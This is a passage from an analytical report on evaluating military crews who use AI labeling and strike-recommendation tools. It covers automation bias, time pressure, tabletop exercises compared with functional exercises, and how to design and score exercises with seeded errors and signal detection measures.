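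In the first experiment, participants who gave way had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who stood by their answer. The gap was almost the same in the second experiment. This suggests that people are most likely to give way when the object is ambiguous to them and the label is wrong. An attacker can try to create both conditions at once, whereas random errors fall on easy and hard cases alike, so random errors may understate what a skilled attacker would achieve.

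Deception can also defeat the crew's usual check. If the crew confirms the software's label by looking at the same camera picture, a disguise that fooled the software may fool them too. Their errors then overlap with the software's, as in the earlier 100-object example. A separate radar or a radio call would be a better check, but jamming may have blocked both.

An attacker could exploit distrust as well as over-trust. Repeated false alarms might persuade a crew to switch the software off before the real attack. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, earlier tested AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot turned the tool off before it could help. Nobody had deceived that pilot's software, but the case shows that trained people can reject such tools. Neither Holbrook and colleagues nor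 Horowitz and Kahn put participants against an opponent who adapted to them, so how often deliberate deception would get past a crew remains an open question.

### Time pressure

A short decision window can worsen the software's output before the crew see it. A radar track builds up over successive sweeps, so a label produced after two seconds rests on less data than one produced after twenty. Waiting for more data makes the label more reliable but leaves the crew less time to check it, and they may have no time left to reject it.

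Sherry and Bashatah compare the time between the start of a problem and the hazardous event with the time needed to notice the problem, act and let the machine respond. Both times vary, so comparing averages can miss failures. Suppose the airfield crew usually need 15 seconds to check a label and stop an engagement, but occasionally need 30. With 100 seconds available, they always finish. If rain degrades the input and cuts the warning to 25 seconds, they fail on the slow occasions, which also become more frequent because a blurred picture takes longer to check.

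A human can be supervising a machine and still have no chance of changing the outcome. Sherry and Bashatah examined 48 crashes of automated vehicles. Of the 35 with usable data, ten were rear-end collisions. In three of those, the driver needed to brake harder, but in the other seven the car would have had to slow more sharply than Sherry and Bashatah considered feasible. Because the sample contains only crashes, it can't be used to estimate how often drivers intervene successfully.

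Certification rules may also assume that operators pay closer attention than they do with today's automation. American guidance on testing large aircraft gives pilots one second to detect a malfunction and three seconds to react. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three-second figure to a 1968 document, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Autopilots have since become more reliable, so pilots have less reason to watch them.

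Newer command software could further reduce the time operators have to respond to a failure. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and can pass work to other agents. They argue that this delegation speeds up activity and leaves less time between a failure and its consequences, while making it harder for operators to keep track of what the system is doing. They base this on a review of 240 testing practices and on reasoning about how agents work. They did not time operators, and they left human supervision for later research because it needs methods outside the review.

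Horowitz and Kahn did not separately test the effect of time limits on automation bias because they considered it well established by earlier research. Holbrook and colleagues let participants study the final image for as long as they liked. Neither experiment can therefore show how much more damage a wrong label does when the crew have 10 seconds instead of 30. To measure this, a researcher would have to show different crews the same images and vary the time limit and the correctness of the label independently.

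Such an experiment would have to allow that following the software may be sensible under pressure. Suppose the software is right 95 per cent of the time and a crew with five seconds to look are right 70 per cent of the time. The crew will do better on average by always following the software, even though they will then catch none of its errors. Relying on it in a hurry becomes dangerous when its accuracy has fallen and the crew don't know it, as with the Air Force program.

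### Confidence figures and explanations

Designers often try to solve the problem by showing the operator how confident the software is. This can work if the figures are calibrated, meaning that labels shown at 60 per cent confidence are right about 60 per cent of the time. The operator then knows which labels to check first. The Air Force program's 90 per cent would have steered operators away from checking labels that were mostly wrong. Confidence displays therefore need their own test under degraded conditions, because figures that are well calibrated in clear weather may not be in rain.

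General assurances have a similar weakness. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training", which raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. They randomised this description separately from the correctness of the suggestion, so participants could not use it to judge whether a particular suggestion was right. The effect is small, but the description is close to the assurance a crew gets from a certificate. Certifying a system could therefore slightly increase reliance on it, including in conditions the certificate does not cover.

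An explanation could help an operator reject a wrong label. If the system displays "Hostile because there was no IFF reply", the crew might ask whether the aircraft's transponder has failed. But reading takes time, and Larwood and colleagues list a recommendation that needs too much thought as a failure in its own right. A fluent message can also be more persuasive without being more informative. In Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment, two robots replied aloud to participants' choices with remarks such as "I don't agree", which were not explanations. Participants reversed their identification in 67.9 and 68.9 per cent of disagreements with these robots, modestly more than the 65.1 per cent for a robot that only displayed its label as text.

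Another proposal is to make people think before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar interventions reduced over-reliance. In their own study, however, participants committed to an answer, with no time limit, before the robot spoke, and most still gave way when it disagreed. Their study had no comparison group that heard the robot first, so committing early may have helped somewhat, but it was not enough. A counter-drone crew also may not have time to commit to an answer first.

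### From volunteers to trained crews

Trained crews should be able to identify aircraft, so they have less reason to take advice than the members of the public in Horowitz and Kahn's study. Those participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, even with clear pictures and no time limit, which is little better than guessing between two answers. This weakens Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public is a reasonable stand-in for military operators because fairly junior personnel would identify the aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to differ.

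In the survey, more skilled participants relied less on AI. Those who got every practice round right switched in 18 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Holbrook's more confident participants also held to their decisions more firmly. Together, these results suggest that a competent crew would give way to a wrong label less often than volunteers do. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they call for studies with military and police personnel.

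Short experiments may understate other risks. An operator might become complacent after six months of correct labels in a way that nobody does over 12 trials. Volunteers are also not tired and, unlike the Patriot crews, have not been taught for years to trust the equipment. Of the 18 pooled experiments on degrees of automation, 14 used students and only three used experts. The type of participant did not appear to change the results, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference. Other studies have similar limits. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of humans working with autonomous systems, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited real-world applicability.

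Experiments also differ in whether participants get feedback. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes the usual experiment, in which participants learn the correct answer after each decision and can judge how good the machine is. People generally trust more accurate machines more. Holbrook's participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they couldn't discover that its advice was worthless. Military trainers can provide that feedback, but in combat it may arrive late or never, particularly when the object has been destroyed.

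Training about AI may help, but perhaps not at first. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. In the nine-country survey, the predicted rate of switching in response to AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience, 25 per cent among those in the middle and 16 per cent among those with the most. The survey compared different people and did not test the effect of a course, and very few participants knew much about AI. Still, the results are a reason to check whether a brief introduction to a new system leaves a crew more willing to follow its mistakes.

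People who distrust AI in principle may still rely on it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, several participants wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following the robot blindly. They were explaining a moral choice in writing, whereas Holbrook's participants were deciding what they had seen. A person can reject a machine's advice on whether an attack is right but accept its identification of what is in the picture, and that identification may determine who is killed.

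## How does an exercise differ from a tabletop discussion of ethics?

People who say they distrust AI may still follow its advice, so a certificate based on a discussion supports different claims from one based on an exercise.

### Talking and operating

The U.S. Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sorts exercises by whether participants talk or act. In its exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), it classes seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games as "discussion-based", and drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises as "operations-based". The doctrine is meant for civil emergencies, but its categories also fit exercises with an AI tool that recommends strikes, as the invented examples in the last column illustrate.

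| Type | What participants do | With the strike tool |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations on plans and procedures | An engineer explains how the tool ranks targets |
| Workshop | Write a plan, policy or procedure together | Staff draft a rule for refusing a recommendation |
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss the problems in a scenario with a facilitator | Officers say whether they would approve a strike |
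| Game | Make decisions under set rules, often in opposing teams | One team hides launchers while the other chooses which recommendations to follow |
| Drill | Practise a single function against a set standard | An operator requests a new picture against a stopwatch |
| Functional exercise | Run a command post in real time while most forces are simulated | A crew handles recommendations while controllers play the aircraft |
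| Full-scale exercise | Move real people and equipment, often from several organisations | Aircraft fly while the crew works at its consoles |

Adding time pressure to a discussion is not enough to make it an exercise. FEMA classes games as discussion-based even when they are fast and stressful, and players use no actual resources. People working with cards and a stopwatch may feel hurried, but without a screen they can't make mistakes such as overlooking a timestamp. Using real equipment is not enough either. A drill has a narrow focus and a fixed standard, and Patriot crews passed such drills without learning to question the computer.

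A functional exercise comes closest to testing a crew with its software. Staff work in real time, controllers feed in events from a prepared list, and evaluators compare what people do with what the procedures require.

### The same strike, twice

Suppose an AI tool at a command post recommends a strike on a rocket launcher beside a warehouse. The recommendation is based on a 40-minute-old image. Since then the launcher has driven off and a delivery lorry has parked in its place, but nobody at the post knows that. The only aircraft in range must head back to base in 90 seconds.

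In the tabletop version, a facilitator describes the recommendation, the old picture and the deadline to a commander, a legal adviser, an intelligence officer and an operator. The operator says she would ask for a newer picture, and everyone agrees. The legal adviser asks who can refuse the strike when the commander is away, and two people name different officers. The commander would act on a 40-minute-old picture if the launcher were about to fire on a town, but the legal adviser would not if workers might be in the warehouse. In an hour, the group has heard what the operator says she would do, found a disagreement about values and discovered a gap in the chain of authority, which may be enough on its own to justify the hour.

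But the hardest part of the operator's job is noticing how old the picture is, and nobody at the table had to do that because the facilitator mentioned it.

In the exercise, the operator is at her console with other work to do. The recommendation arrives like any other, with the time of the picture in small type in a corner. It is an error the testers have seeded, and their log shows that she opens the picture after 20 seconds and asks for a new one at 50. A new picture takes a minute to arrive, so it would reach her at 110 seconds, after the aircraft has gone. The plan everyone endorsed at the table can't work, and she has to approve or refuse the strike on the information she has.

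If the testers run 20 crews, they can count how many notice an error and how many actually refuse. Suppose nine crews approve the strike without noticing the age of the picture, four notice it and approve anyway, and seven refuse. Thirteen crews have hit the lorry, but the nine need a display that makes old pictures obvious, while the four may need a clearer rule. Testers would also have to include old pictures where the launcher is still there, or a crew could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

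The exercise could easily miss the gap in authority, which would show up only if the commander happened to be away during a run.

### Ethical questions on a checklist

Some tools for the ethical review of military AI are lists of questions that a project team can answer at a desk. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit includes one such list on the page *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. It prompts teams to check whether they have tested every part of the system, from the sensor to the model and its environment. They should also check whether the system is robust against natural and adversarial disturbances, poisoned data, human error and malicious use. Where applicable, they should use red-teaming and consider whether end users understand how the system produces its outputs and what those outputs mean.

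These are good prompts, and natural and adversarial disturbances correspond closely to degraded and adversarial input. But none of the testing questions covers how long users have to decide or whether they catch a wrong output. A team could also answer the question about users' understanding by interviewing them, but the operator in the strike case might correctly explain that the tool relies on stored pictures and still not check when this one was taken.

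Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School tried to make such ethical questions easier to test. They wrote each ethical risk as a question that a commander can use as a checklist item before an operation. Procurement staff can rewrite the same question as a "shall" statement, a contractual requirement that testers can check.

How well this works depends on the question. One item in the school's machine-readable list, *simpleType dadmRiskElementNames*, concerns whether a system's lethal functions can be disabled in peacetime and activated only after a verifiable transmission from an accountable authority. An engineer can test that by sending a forged transmission. Another concerns whether the people accountable for a system understand that they remain accountable for decisions they transfer to it. A signed briefing sheet would satisfy that item but would not show whether anyone checks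 the system's recommendations more carefully as a result.

### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethical difficulty

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is trying to quantify how ethically difficult a particular use of an autonomous weapon is and how ready a given system is for that use (DARPA, 2024). "Military operational values" are the principles that guide military personnel in operations, and a central one is adherence to the commander's intent.

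DARPA's call for proposals asked researchers to break ethical values into parts, devise ways to evaluate and quantify them, and build a prototype evaluation system. Seven organisations won contracts, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, which is working with Arizona State University. They are building simulation environments that can generate many versions of a scenario, of increasing ethical difficulty. For the strike tool, an easy version might show a launcher alone in a desert in a recent image. A harder one might place the launcher beside a warehouse during working hours, and a still harder one might use an image that is 40 minutes old.

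DARPA wants the results to give developmental and operational testers a common language. That would be useful because passing 50 easy scenarios means much less than passing 50 hard ones, and testers have no agreed scale for rating difficulty. But any such scale depends on value judgements, such as whether doubt over civilians makes a case harder than doubt over the commander's wishes. The programme's readiness measure applies to the autonomous system, so a good score would not show whether operators would notice its mistakes.

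The announcement contained no results. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

### Do people act as they say they will?

Participants in a tabletop exercise predict their own behaviour. Psychologists have studied how accurate these predictions are, often using trolley problems, in which a person can spare several victims by redirecting the harm to one.

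Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave 192 students a dilemma that seemed real. Each student entered a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter explained that five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock after 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock a single mouse in the other cage instead. The students did not know that the machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

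| | Students in the laboratory | Students who read a description |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 192 | 83 |
| Left the shock on the five mice | 16% | 34% |
| Link between earlier answers and this choice (odds ratio) | 1.35 (p = 0.406) | 2.14 (p = 0.030) |

The last row concerns ten written dilemmas that both groups answered beforehand. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that those answers were unrelated to the students' choices about the mice. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that the written dilemmas predicted the hypothetical choice but not the real one. The answers did predict how much doubt and discomfort students reported in the laboratory.

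The conclusion about prediction is weaker than it looks. Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data and pointed out that one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them isn't significant. They tested that difference directly and found it was not significant (p = 0.32), and the study had only a 46 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They did not dispute that the two groups behaved differently on average.

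Later studies found some link between stated and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether two people would receive a real, painful shock or a third person would receive it instead. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, described the connection as "only very modest". In Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), 301 participants chose whose one-dollar bonuses to destroy. Their hypothetical choices from four to five years earlier predicted some of these decisions. A tabletop answer is therefore some evidence of what a person would do, but not enough to certify a crew.

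The direction of the gap is also hard to predict, so a test designer can't correct tabletop answers by a fixed amount. In the mouse study, people making a real decision chose the smaller total harm more often than people answering a hypothetical question. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2012), cited by Bostyn and colleagues, found that people were more willing to hurt others for money in reality than on paper.

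Recent events can change choices too. When participants in the human-shock study faced the same decision a second time, about a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more fairly. A crew that has just hit the wrong vehicle may likewise respond differently to the next recommendation. An exercise with a series of recommendations could reveal this, whereas a discussion of a single case could not.

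All these experiments compare real consequences with imagined ones, but a military exercise has no real victims, so they are only indirect evidence that exercises predict behaviour better than discussions do. Virtual-reality research partly fills this gap. Bostyn and colleagues cite *Virtual Morality* (2016) as evidence that people may be more willing to sacrifice one person for several in a simulation than on paper. This difference is in the same direction as in the mouse study, and it suggests that acting out a decision can change it even when nobody gets hurt.

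A more important limit of the trolley experiments is that the experimenter tells participants the facts, including how many mice are in each cage and what the button does. In the strike case, the crew's main difficulty is noticing that the picture is old, which a dilemma with all its facts supplied does not test. Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments are more relevant, because participants had to identify a target themselves and most deferred to a robot that disagreed. Few of them would probably have predicted this in a tabletop discussion.

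### Which error rate is acceptable?

An exercise can measure how often a crew makes mistakes, but it can't determine how many mistakes are acceptable. Suppose testers compare two rules for handling old pictures, using the same 100 recommendations each time:

| Rule | Wrong strikes | Launchers that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Use your judgement | 6 | 10 |
| Refuse any picture more than ten minutes old | 2 | 30 |

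The stricter rule prevents four wrong strikes but lets 20 more launchers escape, or five for each wrong strike avoided. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the launchers would have hit and who might have been near the wrong targets. More runs would make the numbers more precise but wouldn't answer that question. Commanders, lawyers and political leaders have to argue it out, and a tabletop discussion is a sensible place to do it. They should agree on a limit before they see the test results, because otherwise they will be tempted to set it wherever the crews happened to score.

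Tabletops have other advantages. They need little more than a room, a scenario and an experienced facilitator, while full-scale exercises are typically the most complex and expensive type. Officials can discuss situations they would not want to be seen rehearsing, such as a strike near an embassy or on an ally's territory. FEMA advises facilitators to remind participants that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", which may help a junior officer admit that she would not dare to overrule her commander. But because nobody can fail in a no-fault environment, a tabletop is unsuitable as a certification test.

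### From the table to the console and back

FEMA recommends a progressive programme in which each exercise builds on the last. Full-scale exercises put into practice plans that people may have developed in discussion and refined in smaller exercises.

For the strike tool, a tabletop would come first, to establish who can refuse a strike and what rate of wrong strikes is tolerable. Participants in a workshop would then write the procedure for handling old pictures. A simple drill would show that a new picture takes a minute to arrive, before anyone paid for a larger exercise. A functional exercise would show whether crews notice old pictures and follow the procedure while they are busy and the network is failing.

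Some findings would then need another tabletop discussion. If the procedure requires a new picture and crews can't get one within 90 seconds, the officers have to decide whether to have crews refuse by default, let them accept older pictures for certain targets, or delay fielding the tool until pictures arrive faster.

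## How is a realistic exercise designed and scored?

An exercise for a crew and its software follows the same plan as any other weapons test. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) reduce that plan to four steps in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon. The steps are to identify the system's tasks, choose measurable outcomes for them, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test cases that support conclusions across those conditions. They argue that AI leaves the steps unchanged but makes the usual ways of carrying them out less effective. For the counter-drone crew, the main difficulty is picking test cases, because good software makes so few mistakes that many crews could finish an exercise without having to correct one.

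The Pentagon's guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives developmental testers more detailed advice. A second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that act physically on their own, but not decision aids that don't. It would apply to a gun that fires unless the crew stop it, but not to software that only labels dots on a screen. Neither guidebook is binding.

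### Mission, crews and pass criteria

Testers first describe the mission and the operating envelope precisely enough to test. For the airfield, they might specify a two-person crew on an eight-hour shift, facing single quadcopters by day or night, in rain up to a stated rate.

The description must also state what happens if the crew do nothing. If the gun waits for approval, it will not fire while the crew hesitates, but if it fires unless stopped, the same hesitation lets it shoot down the object. For systems that wait for approval, the Department of Defense recommends that testers concentrate on whether the display lets people make an informed decision. For systems that act unless stopped, it recommends checking whether the system alerts people to anomalies and whether people respond effectively. Because these tests differ, a crew's pass in one mode does not count as a pass in the other.

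Experts can find some faults through desk analysis before any range testing. In systems-theoretic process analysis, they take each command that a person or machine can give and ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or too long. The autonomous-systems guidebook describes experts doing this for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, they found another 50 safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handovers between human and machine. These led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Asking the same questions might have drawn attention to the Patriot order that caused a launch by readying launchers in automatic mode.

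The crews should come from the units that will receive the equipment and have the same training those units will get. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense advises judging training quality with representative users rather than "engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". For the airfield, testers might pick 12 crews, some who have just finished the course and some who finished it several months ago, and run part of the exercise at the end of a night shift.

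Testers then fix the pass criteria, before anyone has seen a result. An invented set for the airfield might read:

- In every condition, crews reject at least 80 per cent of wrong labels before the decision window closes.
- In every condition, crews accept at least 90 per cent of correct labels.
- In every condition, crews do better with the software than without it.

The words "in every condition" matter because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Crews that catch 95 per cent of wrong labels in seven conditions and 25 per cent in the eighth average 86 per cent, and an opponent who learns of the eighth condition will try to create it. Testers should also decide beforehand what would void a run. Without that rule, planners can rescript awkward events, as the Army's planners did when testing the new Patriot software.

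The Department of Defense distinguishes experimentation from this kind of test. In an experiment, testers explore what a new system can do and may change the success criteria as they learn. That is sensible early in development, but meeting criteria that changed during the event should not earn a system a certificate.

### Eight conditions

The exercise varies the three stressors independently, with two settings each.

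| Stressor | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded input | Clear radar and camera pictures | Noise and gaps in both |
| Adversarial input | Objects behave as what they are | Some drones fly like gulls or send a friendly code |
| Decision window | 100 seconds | 25 seconds |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. If 12 crews each judge 10 tracks in each condition, the exercise produces 12 × 8 × 10 = 960 decisions, or 80 per crew and 120 per condition.

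In real life a poor picture usually shortens the decision window, so testers have to separate the two deliberately. Otherwise they could not tell whether a crew failed because it saw badly or because it had to hurry, and the remedies are different. To combine a clear picture with 25 seconds, they can launch a drone from behind a hangar 500 metres away. To combine a poor picture with 100 seconds, they can add noise that blurs the drone but leaves it detectable at 2 kilometres. They should also change the order of the conditions from crew to crew, so that practice and tiredness don't always affect the same ones. The share of hostile drones should vary too, so that crews can't predict whether the next drone is hostile by counting the earlier ones.

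Besides adding noise, testers can do the "failure path testing" recommended in the autonomous-systems guidebook. They deliberately supply invalid inputs, slow or break the network, or crash the software, then check whether the system reports the problem clearly and recovers. At the airfield, they might freeze the radar feed for eight seconds. If the screen keeps showing the drone's last position as though it were current, the crew have no sign that it is out of date.

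Scripted tracks allow a fair comparison between crews, but a real opponent reacts to what the crew do. For this reason the Department of Defense recommends setting aside resources for "free play", in which all participants can act as they choose, and following up any unexpected behaviour. No two crews will face the same events in free play, so its results should not be counted among the 960 scored decisions. They are better used to find new cases for the next scripted exercise.

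### Crew alone, software alone and both together

In a March 2026 call named MYSTIC DEPOT, the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness", or reusable infrastructure for running and scoring AI tests. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the harness should reproducibly simulate network degradation, run automated red-teaming, and let experts assess workload, usability and mission performance for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The announcement, which Peck quoted in Military Times, includes the question of whether human-AI teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone".

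Testers need all three arms because a team's score means little by itself. In these invented results, each figure is the share of tracks handled correctly:

| Condition | Crew alone | Software alone | Crew with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, no deception, 100 seconds | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| Noisy picture, deception, 25 seconds | 70% | 55% | 58% |

Crews using the software scored 58 per cent, while crews without it scored 70 per cent in the same rain against the same decoys. Following the software made them worse, so they should switch it off in such weather. Without that comparison, someone might blame the rain and the decoys for the 58 per cent. If the crews alone had scored 45 per cent, the same 58 per cent would have been an argument for fielding the software.

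The clear-weather row is harder to interpret because the team beats the crew but falls just short of the software, so it fails the comparison in the announcement. That would be a poor reason to remove the crew if the software's rare mistakes include shooting at a light aeroplane and the crew's are mostly jamming drones a little late. Testers should list the errors by consequence before they compare percentages. Beating a crew that works without the software seems the more natural minimum, since that is what the base already has.

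The software-only arm is cheap because testers replay the tracks without a crew and apply a fixed rule, such as jamming everything labelled "hostile". The crew-only arm costs about as much as the team arm because it needs another 960 human decisions. Crews in the crew-only arm should keep their current radar, camera and radio, or the comparison will overstate the software's benefit. If the same 12 crews serve in both the crew-only and team arms, half should start with the software and half without it, and the tracks should differ between arms so that nobody recognises them.

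A harness of the kind the Defense Innovation Unit wants could handle the replaying, the degraded feeds and the scoring, but somebody would still have to find 12 representative crews. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that the benchmarks should be hard to game and take their performance baselines from open models. Comparing a vendor's product with an open model can show whether it is better than what anyone can download, but not whether a crew should use either. The red-teaming in the call consists of "adversarial prompts and attack patterns", which suits chatbots and software agents better than a radar watching for a drone disguised as a gull.

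### Too few mistakes to catch

If the software labels 99 per cent of tracks correctly, only about 10 of the 960 decisions in the team arm test whether crews catch an error, little more than one per condition. About 45 per cent of crews would see no wrong label in their 80 tracks. The other 950 decisions show whether crews agree with the software when it is right, which is useful to know but is not the main concern.

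Rain and decoys will probably raise the error rate, but the extra errors would occur in those hard conditions. There would still be almost no errors in clear weather, when a long run of correct labels makes crews least watchful. Testers also cannot rely on a decoy to produce an error, because the software may label it correctly.

Testers can seed errors instead. If they make 20 per cent of the labels wrong, they get 192 errors, or 24 per condition and 16 per crew. That is enough to compare the conditions roughly, though the number needed for a confident pass must be calculated separately. But a crew that sees a wrong label on one track in five soon learns to distrust the software. It will check every label, catch errors it would miss on an ordinary night and reject more correct labels, so the results will reflect suspicion that the testers created.

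Seeded errors must also resemble the software's own mistakes. If testers reverse labels at random, a crew may see a flock of geese marked as a quadcopter and easily spot the error. Real errors tend to involve objects that are hard to classify. Testers can collect them by running the software alone on a large set of recorded and simulated flights, then show them to crews more often than they would normally occur. At a 1 per cent error rate, collecting 192 mistakes would take about 19,200 tracks, which is practical when no crew is needed. The Department of Defense also describes tools that search for regions where a model's output changes sharply, which are promising places to look for mistakes.

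### Acceptance, override and time

Each decision in the team arm falls into one of four groups.

| | Crew accept the label | Crew reject the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right | Correct acceptance | Needless override |
| Label is wrong | Missed error | Correct override |

The correct-acceptance rate is the share of correct labels that crews accept. The correct-override rate is the share of wrong labels that crews reject before the window closes. Testers have to report both, because a crew can score 100 per cent on one of them by accepting every label or rejecting every label. They should also count wrong "hostile" labels separately from wrong "friendly" ones, because a wrong "hostile" label can get a pilot killed and a wrong "friendly" label can let a drone through.

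The Department of Defense recommends checking whether people's reliance on a system matches its performance across operational conditions. Suppose the software is 99 per cent accurate in clear weather and crews accept 97 per cent of its labels, but in rain its accuracy drops to 60 per cent and crews still accept 95 per cent. The crews have hardly noticed the drop, and their high score in clear weather came more from the software than from their own judgement.

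Time to intervene runs from when a wrong label appears to when the crew have stopped its effect. Sherry and Bashatah propose counting the share of interventions that finish too late, and they treat less than 0.1 per cent as acceptable. With only 192 seeded errors, the airfield exercise can show that a system fails this standard but not that it meets it, because a single late response is already 0.5 per cent.

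A certification test must count a crew that never responds as late. Sherry and Bashatah excluded 13 cases from their crash study because they lacked usable data, in some cases because the operator never intervened. That is reasonable in a study of response times, but in a certification test it would leave the worst failures out of the score.

Timing recognition and reaction separately also helps. If an airfield crew notice a wrong label within 5 seconds and spend the next 15 looking for the cancel button, the designers should move the button. A better button won't help if the crew spend 15 seconds wondering what they are looking at.

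### Workload and situation awareness

Two crews can make the same decisions with very different amounts of effort, and an operator who catches every error by concentrating hard for an hour may not be able to do so for an eight-hour shift. To measure workload, testers can ask operators to rate it after each run. They can also give operators a side task, such as answering radio calls, and watch for slower answers. The Department of Defense recommends measuring workload when things go wrong as well as when they go to plan, within safety limits.

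Situation awareness is harder to measure because people who have lost track of events may not know it. The same guidebook therefore recommends measures beyond self-report but warns planners not to promise them unless they will pay for them. In a simulator, testers can stop the action, blank the screens and ask the operator where each object is, what it is doing and where it will be in 30 seconds, then compare the answers with the log. Frequent interruptions would disturb the crew's work, so it is better to stop only a few runs.

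These measures explain the decision scores but can't replace them. In its advice on human-machine teams, the Department of Defense asks for more than questionnaires about users' opinions, but also cautions that reaction time and accuracy may not capture human performance in a complex setting. For example, a crew might correctly reject a wrong label in time because it believed the radar was broken, a reason that won't help it with the next drone.

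### Skill and caution

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Here the crew's task is to spot wrong labels. A hit is the override of a wrong label, and a false alarm is the override of a correct one. The hit rate is therefore the correct-override rate, and the false-alarm rate is 100 per cent minus the correct-acceptance rate. The theory gives a measure of skill, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and a measure of bias, c:

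d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 80 per cent into 0.84, 20 per cent into −0.84 and 95 per cent into 1.64. A higher d′ means the crew are better at telling wrong labels from right ones. A positive c means they are reluctant to override, a negative c means they are inclined to, and a c of zero means they lean neither way.

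| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overridden (hits) | 80% | 95% |
| Correct labels overridden (false alarms) | 20% | 50% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| c | 0 | −0.82 |

The two crews are almost equally good at telling correct labels from wrong ones. Crew B catches more errors because it rejects far more labels of every kind, so a tester who looked only at hits would prefer it. With 16 wrong and 64 correct labels each, B would catch about two more errors than A and reject about 19 more correct labels. B probably needs better information about how often the software is right, rather than more practice at recognising drones. A crew with a d′ near zero can't tell correct labels from wrong ones with the picture and the time available, and changing how much it trusts the software won't fix that.

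The theory can also show how much seeding might distort the results. Imagine a crew whose only aim is to be right as often as possible. If a share *p* of the labels is wrong, its best level of caution is:

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

With Crew A's skill, a d′ of 1.68, the formula gives:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Best c | Wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (seeded exercise) | 0.82 | 51% |
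| 1% (ordinary service) | 2.73 | 3% |

The same crew, with the same eyesight and training, would catch about half the errors in the exercise and almost none at the airfield. Its behavior would be sensible in both settings, because 99 labels in 100 are right at the airfield and most of the crew's doubts there would be mistaken.

Real crews don't calculate this way, and the formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing a wrong label is about 25 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best c at a 1 per cent error rate returns to roughly 0.82. This is a reason to tell crews plainly how much harm a wrong shot would do, and not to quote a catch rate from a heavily seeded exercise as though it applied in service. The d′ should carry over better than the catch rate, though it too will fall if crews look less carefully in service.

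These formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, which may not describe what a crew sees. A hit rate of 100 per cent also has no finite z, and with only 16 errors per crew, some crews will catch them all. Testers then have to apply a small correction or combine results from several crews.

### Seeding without spoiling the test

The simplest remedy is to seed fewer errors and run more tracks. With errors seeded at 5 per cent, the 960 decisions contain 48 errors, or six per condition. Getting back to 192 errors would take 3,840 decisions, four times as many, and few programmes could spare the crews for that.

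Testers could instead give different crews different error rates. If four crews work at 5 per cent, four at 10 and four at 20, the exercise contains 112 errors. It also shows how quickly crews become suspicious, so testers can estimate what would happen at 1 per cent. The estimate will be rough, because with only four crews at each rate, one unusually sharp crew could shift it.

A third approach is to give each crew 60 correct labels before the first wrong one. Because it follows a long reliable spell, that first error comes closest to what the crew would face in service. Later errors can come faster, so that testers can compare conditions. Twelve crews provide only 12 first errors, so testers would do well to put them all in one or two conditions.

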